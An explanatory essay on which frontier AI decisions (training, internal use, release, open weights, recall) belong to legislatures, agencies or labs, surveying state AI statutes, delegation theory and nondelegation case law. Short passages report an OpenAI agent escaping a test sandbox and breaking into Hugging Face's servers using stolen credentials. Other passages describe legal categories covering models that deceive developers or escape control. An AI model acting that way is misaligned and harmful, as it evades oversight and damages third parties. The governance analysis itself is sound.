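# Which frontier AI decisions belong to legislatures rather than labs or agencies

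## What is decided when a frontier AI model is built and released, and who decides it now?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model with capabilities at or near the highest level yet reached. The companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called labs. Building and releasing a frontier model involves deciding whether to train it, how much danger to accept, who may use it, whether to publish it for anyone to copy, and when to withdraw it. In the United States, labs make nearly all of these decisions. Critics and defenders of that arrangement disagree about which decisions an elected legislature should make itself, which it may leave to a regulator or a president, and which can stay with the labs.

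"Frontier" has no natural definition, so a law has to set a threshold, and most laws base it on computing power. California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI statutes, all count a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it, including later rounds of training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its comparable category above 10²⁵ operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that computing power is an attractive measure because a lab can estimate it before training starts and others can verify it. The drawback is that computing power is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, a very capable model may fall below the threshold.

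Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or only inside the lab (internal deployment). The state laws use the word more narrowly. Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a lab deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and giving an outside evaluator access does not count. A lab can therefore use a model extensively, and take considerable risk with it, before deploying it in California's sense.

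A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A lab that keeps the weights on its own servers can sell access and later withdraw it. If it publishes the weights instead, the model is called an open-weights model, and anyone with enough computing power can run it, alter it and pass it on.

### Statute, rule and order

Congress makes a federal statute when both houses pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two thirds of each house override a veto. This usually takes months or years, and afterwards only another statute or a court ruling that it is unconstitutional can undo it. An agency rule, or regulation, binds everyone it covers in much the same way, but an agency such as the Commerce Department writes it under a power granted by statute. The agency normally has to publish a draft and consider comments,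 both to make a rule and to amend it. A court can strike the rule down if the agency has gone beyond the statute.

An agency order is narrower and quicker. It applies to a named company or product, and where a statute permits, an agency can issue one in days and withdraw it just as fast. A company that objects has to appeal or sue. Presidents can issue executive orders alone and overnight. These orders mostly direct the executive branch and need a basis in the Constitution or a statute, and the next president can revoke them with a signature. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers of the most advanced models to report to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

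*Legal Considerations* compares statutes with agency regulations. Agencies can write more detailed rules than Congress, update them more easily and draw on deeper expertise. Statutes are slower and harder to pass, but they have greater democratic legitimacy and are more resilient, because several legal challenges that can defeat a regulation are not available against a statute.

Legislatures often share the job of setting thresholds with agencies, and California has tried two ways of doing this within about a year. The final version of SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency change the computing threshold starting in 2027, but it fixed a training-cost floor of $100 million in the statute. SB 53, its successor, keeps the computing threshold in the statute. A state department reviews the threshold every year but can only recommend changes,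 which the legislature has to vote on.

### The decisions in the order they arise

The lab alone decides whether to train a model. It can stop a training run at any point and lose only time and money, and until somebody uses the model, the danger to outsiders is mostly that a thief takes the weights. From January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois will forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The statement registers the company by listing its names, addresses, main owners and contact people. Neither state reviews the plan to train.

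Once a model works, the lab can use it inside the company to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. The lab can later switch the model off, but it cannot undo what the model has already done, including its contributions to the next model. People outside the lab also bear some of the risk. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The harm happened during a test, so a rule that applies only at release would not have covered it. Internal use is still the lab's own decision, though California attaches duties to it. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, a document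 on how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal use and describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. The developer must also send the state a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use; the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. But the company writes the framework itself, and no official has to approve the use.

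Around this point, and often earlier in a standing policy, the lab decides what it will treat as dangerous. A threshold might be the level of skill at which a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. The lab also chooses which safeguards a model above the threshold needs and how much risk may remain with those safeguards in place. These choices are formally easy to reverse, since the lab can rewrite the document, but later decisions depend on them. Most of the people who would be harmed by a threshold set too high are neither customers nor shareholders of the lab.

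Labs release many models to selected customers before releasing them to everyone. This step is fairly reversible because the lab can cut a customer off quickly, and the risk falls on the customers and those they deal with. The lab's choice of customers also matters, because early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws is an advantage in both defence and attack. General release spreads the risk to the public. The lab still holds the weights and can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but withdrawal becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on the model, and it doesn't undo harm already done. For either kind of release, SB 53 requires a public transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, but no official has to review the report before the model is released.

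Publishing a model's weights is the only step that cannot be reversed. Users can remove the safeguards, copies spread across borders, and the risk falls on everyone, including people in countries whose governments had no part in the decision. In the United States, the lab makes this decision too. California's definition of deployment includes making a model available for modification and copying, so publishing weights triggers the same transparency report requirement as opening a chatbot to the public and adds no further duty.

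The last decision is whether to restrict or recall a model. A restriction hurts the lab and customers who lose a tool, but an official or the lab can lift it later. Failing to restrict a dangerous model hurts everyone else. A lab can immediately withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but none of the three state laws gives an official the power to order it to. The federal executive acted under older law through a Commerce Department order in June 2026, and plaintiffs have now turned to the courts as well.

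On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Department of Justice, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The state argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance under state law, Boone reports, and wants a judge to order changes in its practices and make it give up profits from risky practices. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Four days earlier, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups had sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). If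 a court grants the coalition's request, a judge will have used general law to impose a pause that no legislature has voted on.

### What the law requires of a lab today

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no statute on when a lab may release a frontier model. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no bill had enough support. Senate negotiators had a draft at the time, and Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would give the federal government power to block models and would override state AI laws. The November elections have not settled the matter. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections and treats a federal standard as a possibility. For now, labs act under their own safety policies,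 and the only statutory duties written for frontier models are in state law.

California acted first, with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". The legislature agreed to changes that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one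 more piece of a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) stresses how closely the three laws match. Much of their wording is identical, so they are more alike than "patchwork" suggests. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force.

All three laws put their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, report serious incidents, and make no materially misleading statements about any of this. The laws target catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help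 with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of main duties | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Disclosure statement January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |
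| Receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also to the attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

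The duty to report incidents covers only death or bodily injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, with no reported injuries, would probably qualify only under the deception clause, if at all.

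The laws leave most of the substantive decisions to the lab. The framework must describe how the company defines its danger thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. No provision sets those thresholds or a limit on acceptable risk, and none allows the state to refuse a release. California's lawmakers stated that their intent was "to create more transparency" and that safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

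The laws turn a lab's promise into a legal duty, because a large developer can be penalized for failing to comply with its own framework. The first public dispute over this duty came within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied (Nolan 2026). But a lab can loosen its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, and a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

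Illinois and New York each go further than California. An Illinois auditor, who may have no financial interest in the lab, will see unredacted documents and report on whether the company has substantially complied with the law. The audit tests whether the lab follows its own framework, so a lab with a lax framework could pass. New York lets its new office write rules to carry out the act and consider further reporting and publication requirements. An agency can therefore expand what the public learns without a new vote in the legislature, but the act does not let it block a model.

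### Must, may and ought

Arguments about who should control frontier AI tend to run three questions together. The first is whether the Constitution requires Congress to make some decisions itself, rather than hand them to an agency, a president or a private company. The second is whether any existing statute lets the executive stop a model today. President Trump answered that one in September 2026, in a post that Roll Call quotes: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" The third is what a legislature ought to decide, which Speaker Mike Johnson addressed the next day when he said of the labs that "they can self-police". His view would need defending even if every lawyer agreed on what the law permits.

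Who may legally decide a question can differ from who should decide it. An old statute might support an order against a kind of model that nobody in Congress had in mind when the statute passed. That order could be lawful and still be a poor way to settle the matter. There may also be good democratic reasons for Congress to vote on open weights, even if no court would ever require it to.

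## Why should a legislature decide rather than a president, an agency or a company?

The classic argument for keeping lawmaking with the legislature comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise* of 1689. Locke held that a law binds people only if they have consented to the body that made it. Legislators hold their lawmaking power on behalf of the people who chose them, so he concluded in section 141 that they "cannot pass it over to others", because the people gave them a power "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators".

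Locke also wanted laws to come from an assembly and to take a general form. He argued that people who interpret and enforce the rules in their own case get them wrong, out of passion or interest, and that one man who commands a hundred thousand others is more dangerous than a hundred thousand separate individuals. He also pointed out that when an assembly dissolves, its members go home and live under the laws they passed.

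By this standard, a lab that writes its own danger threshold and then decides whether its model falls below it is judging its own case. But Locke's argument also protects the lab. He thought no government may take property without the consent of the majority or its representatives, and that rulers must govern by "declared and received Laws, and not by extemporary Dictates". An official's order that a lab withdraw a model would violate the same principle if no standing rule supported it.

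Locke did not explain where making a law ends and carrying it out begins, and every law leaves something for officials to settle. Candeub (2021) therefore treats delegation as a matter of degree. He argues that all-or-nothing rules either reduce Congress to an advisory board or make the whole administrative state unconstitutional. He would have Congress make the big decisions and the executive make the smaller ones that implement them, but this does not settle what makes a decision big.

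### What an assembly adds

Voters elect both Congress and the president, so elections alone cannot justify preferring Congress. In *Representative Lawmaking* (2009), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes the choice as one between "two different sets of democratic credentials" and looks for another reason to prefer legislatures.

One advantage of a legislature is its size. Congress has 535 voting members, compared with a single president. Waldron explains this advantage with Aristotle's comparison to a shared meal, which can be better than one that a single host provides because each guest brings something different. He prefers this to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as a group grows, provided its members are reasonably competent. Condorcet himself expected competence to fall as assemblies grew. Legislators bring, among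 other things, knowledge of different interests. Waldron points out that information about whom a law will hurt does not reach lawmakers "automatically or by magic". A ban on open weights, for example, would affect university researchers, small software firms and a hospital that runs a model on its own machines to keep patient records private in different ways.

Political scientists object that a few committee chairs hold the real power. Waldron answers that if a new democracy asked them for advice, they would still recommend a chamber of several hundred members. His answer shows how widely people share the instinct for a large legislature, but not that Congress works as such a legislature should. The argument also doesn't cover foreigners who would suffer from a dangerous model, since they have no representative in the chamber.

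Another advantage of legislatures is that everyone knows they make law, while judges present their work as applying law that already exists. The lawsuits of November 2026, for example, ask courts to restrain AI companies. A judge who ordered a pause would have to justify it through precedent and the wording of old causes of action, even though the real question is whether society wants one. Waldron concedes that legislatures may not have this advantage over agencies, since the public widely understands that agencies make rules.

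He also connects representation with generality. A law should address classes of people and conduct, and a statute that punishes a named person, known as a bill of attainder, is an abuse. The argument for letting a legislature decide therefore also limits what it should decide. Congress can set the conditions for releasing any model with a given dangerous ability, but it is poorly suited to voting on whether OpenAI may release a particular one.

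The law professor David Schoenbrod, in *Delegation and Democracy* (1999), favors decisions by legislatures mainly because voters then know whom to blame. One fifth of the members can force a recorded vote, and a challenger at the next election can look up how the incumbent voted. Delegation, he argues, lets legislators vote for a popular goal and leave an agency to impose the burdens. His main example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which passed almost unanimously. One of the few provisions that members fought over required a 90 percent cut in three pollutants from new cars, and it was the only section that itself imposed a duty on anyone. Schoenbrod is convinced that if Congress had been unable to delegate the problem of leaded gasoline, it would have acted years before the Environmental Protection Agency did. Nobody can check that, and Congress might equally have done nothing.

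Members could support a bill telling an agency to keep frontier AI both safe and competitive as easily as they support clean air. But if they voted on a bill banning publication of the weights of any model above a stated level of capability in biology, they would have to choose, on the record, between researchers who want the weights and people who fear what others would do with them.

### The case for the executive

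Jerry Mashaw argued in *Prodelegation* (1985) that delegating decisions to the executive can be more democratic than having Congress make them. The president heads the administration and is the only official the whole country elects on national questions. Broad statutes let policy change when voters change the president, whereas a detailed statute stays in force until Congress has the votes to amend it.

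In later work, which Schoenbrod quotes at length, Mashaw also doubts that voters learn much from recorded votes. No member controls the wording of a bill, so each votes on a package. He argues that voters need a sense of a member's general leanings, such as pro-labor or pro-business, which they can still get when statutes are vague. Detailed statutes can obscure a great deal, since the Clean Air Act runs to hundreds of pages, many of which most citizens could not understand. Voters who dislike delegation can also vote against the members who delegate.

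Schoenbrod replies that voters don't need to read the bill, because a floor fight makes news. He adds that voters must accept or reject a president's record as a whole, so a single regulation rarely decides a presidential election. In a congressional district, a local grievance can make five percent of voters switch sides, which changes the margin by ten points. This argument works well for a rule that closes a factory but less well for frontier AI, where the benefits of a data center are local and the risk of catastrophe is spread over every district. By Schoenbrod's logic, members of Congress would hear more from those who gain than from those at risk, and a president with a national constituency might weigh the risk better.

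Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, made the case for presidential control of agencies when she was a professor. *Presidential Administration* (Kagan, 2001) describes bureaucracy as the part of government that citizens find hardest to see into. When a president openly directs an agency, citizens can see who is responsible. Presidents also have reasons to follow broad opinion, such as re-election, their influence in Washington and their place in history, while congressional committees tend to attract members with special interests in the subject. Rao (2021), who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, also says presidential control supplies "essential democratic accountability".

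Kagan concedes that winning an election reveals little about support for any one policy, and she thinks Mashaw overstated how far presidents control agencies. Her case is strongest when the president acts in public, as Bill Clinton did with his published directives, and weaker when the White House hides its influence, as it did under Ronald Reagan. Most importantly, she asks who should direct a power that Congress has already granted. She contrasts Clinton's directives, which rested on statutes, with President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which had no statutory basis. Her argument therefore gives a president no claim to decide a question about AI that Congress never delegated.

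Critics have since attacked the remaining part of Kagan's argument. Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) concludes, after Donald Trump's first term, that she was right about the benefits and wrong about the risks. White House staff care about the president's agenda, while only the agency has a standing commitment to the statute. Froomkin, in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Structure of the Executive* (2024), argues that Congress loses more when it empowers a president directly than when it empowers an agency. An agency has a limited job and must follow set procedures, while presidents have stronger incentives to test the limits of the law.

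That distinction is now harder to maintain. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), presidents can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions too, though the Court protected the Federal Reserve's governors. Congress can still prescribe the steps an agency must follow, so part of Froomkin's contrast still holds. But a new AI commission would probably answer to the president, whatever its founding statute provided.

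It is also harder for Congress to take power back than to give it away. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed in the same case that a president would probably veto a bill to shrink presidential power, so Congress might need two thirds of each house to pass it. In a full Senate, 34 members could then block a repeal that the other 66 supported.

Democracy has to mean more than following national opinion, or a good poll could replace both Congress and the president. Kagan treats presidents' heavy use of polling as evidence that they pay attention to the public, but notes that they also use it to shape the views they measure. When pollsters ask whether Congress, an agency or the companies should control AI, they collect separate answers, usually from people who have not heard the drawbacks of each choice or whom it would hurt. Those answers can show that people distrust one institution, but not that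 another would do better. Waldron has a similar doubt about direct votes on legislation. He thinks representatives make better laws because they speak for districts and parties, and so bring shared interests into the debate instead of a sum of private wishes.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the objection to delegation in *Interring the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2002). They argue that an official who acts within the terms of a statute exercises executive power, however much discretion the statute leaves, so Congress never gives away lawmaking power by passing a statute. Legal Planet's *The Misleading Argument Against Delegation* (2016) adds that Congress can legislate on any subject within its constitutional powers without giving reasons or evidence, while an agency has far less authority.

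*Reports of the Nondelegation Doctrine's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, a reply to Posner and Vermeule, describes the conventional reading of Locke that they challenge. On this reading, legislative power is the power to make rules for society, and a legislature gives that power away when it grants too much discretion. What an official can do with a power would then matter more than what the power is called. Even if Posner and Vermeule are right about the Constitution, that settles only the legal question. A statute requiring an agency to prevent "unacceptable" AI risk might be a valid grant of executive power and still leave the country without any vote on how much risk is acceptable.

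### Questions of value and questions of fact

A natural compromise is for the legislature to decide questions of value and for experts to decide questions of fact. The legislature would decide how large a chance of mass death society should accept in return for faster medical research, and who should bear the losses. Experts would determine whether a certain model helps an untrained person make a pathogen, which evaluators can investigate with experiments.

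The pressure of re-election is a good reason to keep the factual questions away from elected politicians. *The Politician and the Judge*, an analysis of when officials should face re-election, says that elections discipline officials and remove bad ones. But elections also tempt officials to do what is popular instead of what is right, and they can leave minorities exposed to the majority. Few voters can judge a biosecurity evaluation, so a member of Congress voting on its result would have a strong incentive to pander.

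The division is harder to maintain when the facts are uncertain, as they usually are with a new model. Suppose evaluators put the probability that a model is dangerous at *p*. Let *C* be the harm from blocking a harmless model and *L* the harm from releasing a dangerous one. Blocking then has the lower expected harm when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a wrongful release is 9 times as bad as a wrongful block, the agency should block any model with more than a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 1 percent. Two officials who agree that the probability is 5 percent would make opposite decisions if one used the first ratio and the other used the second, and no experiment could show which ratio is right.

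Officials can present a policy choice as a factual finding. Schoenbrod recounts that early defenders of delegation believed agencies were doing something close to fact-finding, because experts could "pour meaning into these empty congressional formulations". Legislators would repeat that mistake if they let an agency block any model it "finds" unreasonably dangerous. Froomkin has the same worry about statutes that let a president trigger broad powers by making a vague finding.

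Still, a legislature can settle much of the value question in advance by deciding whether the lab must prove safety or the agency must prove danger, how strong the proof must be, and what happens to a model when the evidence is inconclusive. Evaluators then have a factual question to answer. The legislature should also debate some of the technical detail because, as Waldron stresses, the definitions, exceptions and procedures in a statute determine how a principle affects people.

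### Criteria for reserving a decision

Four features strengthen the case for a vote in the legislature.

1. Nobody can undo the decision. None of these authors proposes irreversibility as a test, but it follows from a standard defense of delegation, which Schoenbrod traces to the Supreme Court and rejects: Congress can always repeal what an agency does. Congress cannot repeal a published set of weights.

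2. The decision affects a large part of society. This is the natural reading of Candeub's "big decisions". Froomkin refines it by looking at the breadth of the job more than the vagueness of the instructions. An agency that must do one narrow task "well" has less power than an agency that can choose its tasks.

3. People disagree about the values at stake, or some gain at others' expense. Waldron supplies the main support, and Schoenbrod's demand that legislators vote on "hard choices" points the same way. Estlund, in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, identifies the premise behind Waldron's view: reasonable people disagree about all political matters, so the most that can justify a policy is a fair majority decision that involves a large and diverse body.

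4. The decision shifts power, above all toward whoever makes it. Locke's fear of one man with a hundred thousand at his command lies behind this criterion, and Froomkin gives it a modern form in his objection to concentrating lawmaking power in the presidency. Authority to choose which companies get early access to a model that finds software flaws would be a case in point.

The number of people affected is the least useful criterion for deciding which frontier AI decisions belong to a legislature. A general-purpose model can affect almost everyone, so by that criterion alone nearly every release would go to Congress. Irreversibility is more useful because it singles out the publication of model weights, which can't be undone. Considering whether a decision shifts power can also identify decisions that look minor, such as a customer list, and that neither a lab nor an agency would think of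 sending to a legislature.

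## What may Congress not hand over to anyone else?

Article I of the US Constitution gives "all legislative Powers herein granted" to Congress. The Supreme Court reads those words to mean that Congress may not give its power to make law to anyone else, a rule called the nondelegation doctrine. If Congress passed a statute letting an official block frontier models, a lab that received a blocking order could ask a court to strike the statute down. The challenge would probably fail. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) reports that the Court has struck down only two statutes on this ground, both in 1935.

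### The intelligible principle test

Since 1928 the Court has used a test from *J. W. Hampton v. United States* to decide how much discretion a statute may leave to officials. Congress had set a duty of four cents a pound on barium dioxide, and the president raised it to six under a statute that told him to adjust tariffs to equalize production costs at home and abroad. An importer objected to the increase. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote for a unanimous Court that Congress may confer a power if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for the official to follow, and that equalizing costs was such a principle.

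In its most recent full treatment of the test, the Supreme Court (2025) explained that judges look for the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. They also ask whether the standards are clear enough for courts and the public to tell if the agency has obeyed them.

Both of the provisions that the Court struck down came from the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law of 1933. One let the president ban interstate shipments of oil pumped in excess of state quotas. In *Panama Refining v. Ryan*, the Court held that Congress had given him no criterion or policy for deciding whether, when or how to use the ban. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, which trade groups usually drafted. In *Schechter Poultry v. United States*, the Court ruled unanimously for Brooklyn poultry dealers who had broken the code for live chickens.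 The act listed some aims, such as rehabilitating and expanding the economy, but the Court thought they left the president's discretion "virtually unfettered".

The oil provision covered a narrow subject but gave no instructions. The codes came with instructions of a sort, but they covered nearly all of American business. A law granting power over AI models could have either flaw, giving too little instruction or covering too much.

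Since 1935 the Court has upheld statutes that tell agencies to regulate in the "public interest" or to set "just and reasonable" rates. It reads such phrases together with the rest of the statute, which often narrows them a good deal.

*Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) is the closest precedent for a law about risk. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". Truckers and other businesses argued that Congress had never told the agency how much pollution was too much. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor looser than necessary, and found that this gave the agency enough guidance. He explained that Congress must give more guidance when it confers more power. Congress needs to say almost nothing about which grain stores count as "country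 elevators", but it must give substantial guidance on standards that affect the whole economy. Even then, it does not have to state exactly how much harm is too much. Scalia also wrote that an agency cannot rescue a statute that gives too little guidance by adopting limits of its own.

### The stricter test in *Gundy*

In 2019 Justice Neil Gorsuch tried to replace this test with a tougher one. *Gundy v. United States* concerned a law requiring sex offenders to register. Congress had left the attorney general to specify how the law applied to about half a million people convicted before it passed. In a dissent joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, Gorsuch argued that this let one official write the criminal code for all those people.

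Gorsuch's dissent would allow three kinds of delegation. Congress may decide the policy on private conduct and let another branch "fill up the details". It may write a rule whose application depends on a fact the executive must find. Gorsuch's examples include the Brooklyn Bridge, which Congress approved on condition that the secretary of war found it would not obstruct shipping. Congress may also assign tasks to the president or the courts in areas where the Constitution already gives them authority, such as foreign affairs. For most regulation, the deciding question is whether Congress or the executive made the policy judgment.

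The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change* points out that only four justices supported the old test in *Gundy*. The government won because Justice Samuel Alito cast a fifth vote for it, but he said he would reconsider the test if a majority wanted to. Justice Brett Kavanaugh did not take part. Many lawyers therefore expected the next big case to change the law.

### *FCC v. Consumers' Research*

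That case was about a charge on telephone bills. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, low-income people, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications carriers must pay for it. Each quarter the FCC divides the fund's projected expenses by the carriers' projected revenue, and every carrier owes that share of its own revenue. For the first quarter of 2022 the share was 25.2 percent, so a carrier expecting revenue of $100 million owed $25.2 million. Congress had told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient", without setting a rate or a cap.

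Consumers' Research, a nonprofit organization, argued that this let an agency set a tax. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit agreed that the scheme was unconstitutional, partly because a private company helps run the fund. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling six to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion, joined by Roberts, who had sided with Gorsuch in 2019.

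Kagan first rejected the challengers' special rule for taxes, which would have required Congress to set a rate or an upper limit. The Court had refused to adopt a special test for taxes in 1928 and 1989, and adopting one now would have put at risk the levies that fund the Federal Reserve and insure bank deposits. She also thought a number could be worthless as a limit. On the challengers' theory, a law allowing the FCC to collect up to $5 trillion would be valid, while a law with tight standards but no number would fail.

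Kagan applied the ordinary test and read "sufficient" as both a floor and a ceiling. Someone who asks a friend to order sufficient food for five people does not expect 500 boxes of pizza. But the word means little unless one knows what the money is for, and Kagan found that elsewhere in the statute, which names the groups to help and describes the services they should get. A service must be affordable and essential to education, public health or public safety, and most residential customers must already subscribe to it. The FCC may update the list of services as technology changes, but only within those conditions.

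Gorsuch, with Thomas and Alito, would have required Congress to set a tax rate or possibly a cap. He accepted that the guidance Congress must give depends on the power it confers, but thought taxation serious enough to need "more significant limits", as quoted in Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog. According to the blog, lower courts can be expected to develop the idea that guidance should be proportionate to the power conferred, since Kavanaugh stressed it too. *Justices pass on opportunity to further limit the power of federal agencies* (Howe and Shemtob, 2025) reports that Gorsuch ended by doubting the intelligible principle test itself.

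The dissent's reasoning might extend to a law on blocking AI models, although its rule about rates would not apply directly because a ban is not a tax. The power to take a trillion-dollar company's main product off the market is at least as serious as the power to add a few dollars to a phone bill.

Kavanaugh's separate opinion is probably a better guide to the near future, because a stricter test would be hard to adopt without his vote. He defended the existing test and suggested that it has lasted partly because nobody can agree on a workable replacement. In his view, broad delegations are less worrying now that courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes and require clear language before finding that a statute grants major domestic power. He also wrote that the nondelegation doctrine plays "an even more limited role" in national security and foreign policy, where the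 president has independent constitutional powers.

The last point is especially important for AI because Congress would very likely describe a power to block dangerous models as a national security measure. That label alone shouldn't settle the question, since a ban on selling a chatbot to American customers is also domestic regulation. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees with Gorsuch that broad delegations for emergencies and national security invite abuse, but not with his remedy. Courts may therefore be least willing to demand guidance from Congress in the area that both men consider most open to abuse.

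### Cases the Court has since declined

The Court has declined opportunities to revisit the test. In June 2026 it refused to hear a Georgia refrigerant company's challenge to a 2020 law that requires hydrofluorocarbon use to fall 85 percent by 2036, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*. *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority* (Clark, 2026) describes the refusal as sidestepping a broader fight over the power of Congress.

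*Pheasant v. United States* would have tested the doctrine in criminal law, where a broad delegation seems hardest to defend. In 2021 Gregory Pheasant rode a dirt bike at night, without a working taillight, on federal land near Reno, Nevada. No act of Congress makes that a crime. The secretary of the interior wrote the taillight rule under a 1976 statute that requires the secretary to manage such land and write rules for it, and that punishes violations with up to a year in prison.

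A trial judge dismissed the charge, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court revived it. As the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains, the panel found that the statute contained an intelligible principle and declined to apply a stricter test to rules that carry criminal penalties. It acknowledged that the Supreme Court had never decided whether such rules require a stricter test. The Supreme Court docket for *Gregory W. Pheasant, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) lists outside briefs from the libertarian Cato Institute, public defenders, and Idaho with other states.

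On December 7, 2026, the Court declined to hear the case. Gorsuch dissented (Naham, 2026, *Gorsuch alarmed by 'shift' in 'criminal lawmaking' power to presidency, expresses 'regret'*) and was the only justice to do so (Raw Story, 2026, *Rogue Trump justice turns on colleagues over president's power to make crimes*). He objected that the government had to "puzzle three things together" to find an offense. In his view, elected members of Congress should create federal crimes, not a president or a cabinet secretary who answers to one.

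A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, and justices can vote to hear one without saying so. Still, only four votes were needed to take this case, and neither Thomas nor Alito publicly joined Gorsuch this time. A related petition, *Thomas Keller, Petitioner v. United States of America* (2026), challenges the attorney general's power to write rules under the federal drug laws. The government filed its opposition in July.

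An AI statute could easily be structured like the land law: Congress would set the penalty, and a secretary would decide which models no one may release. For now, the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands, and a California lab challenging such a statute would have to argue that the ruling doesn't apply.

### Did the founders have such a rule?

Gorsuch's test rests on a historical claim that scholars dispute. Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley, in *Delegation at the Founding* (2021), argue that the founding generation had no legal rule against delegating legislative power, as long as Congress could take it back. They read Locke's warning against passing lawmaking power to others as a ban on giving it away permanently. In their view, an official who makes rules under a statute is carrying out the legislature's instructions, however loose.

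The first Congresses did give loose instructions, and Kavanaugh's opinion in the Supreme Court case lists several. In 1789 Congress ordered pensions for wounded soldiers under whatever regulations the president might direct. In 1790 it let three officials grant patents for inventions they thought "sufficiently useful and important". That year it also required traders with Indian tribes to follow whatever rules the president prescribed. In 1794 it allowed the president to stop ships from leaving port whenever "in his opinion, the public safety shall so require".

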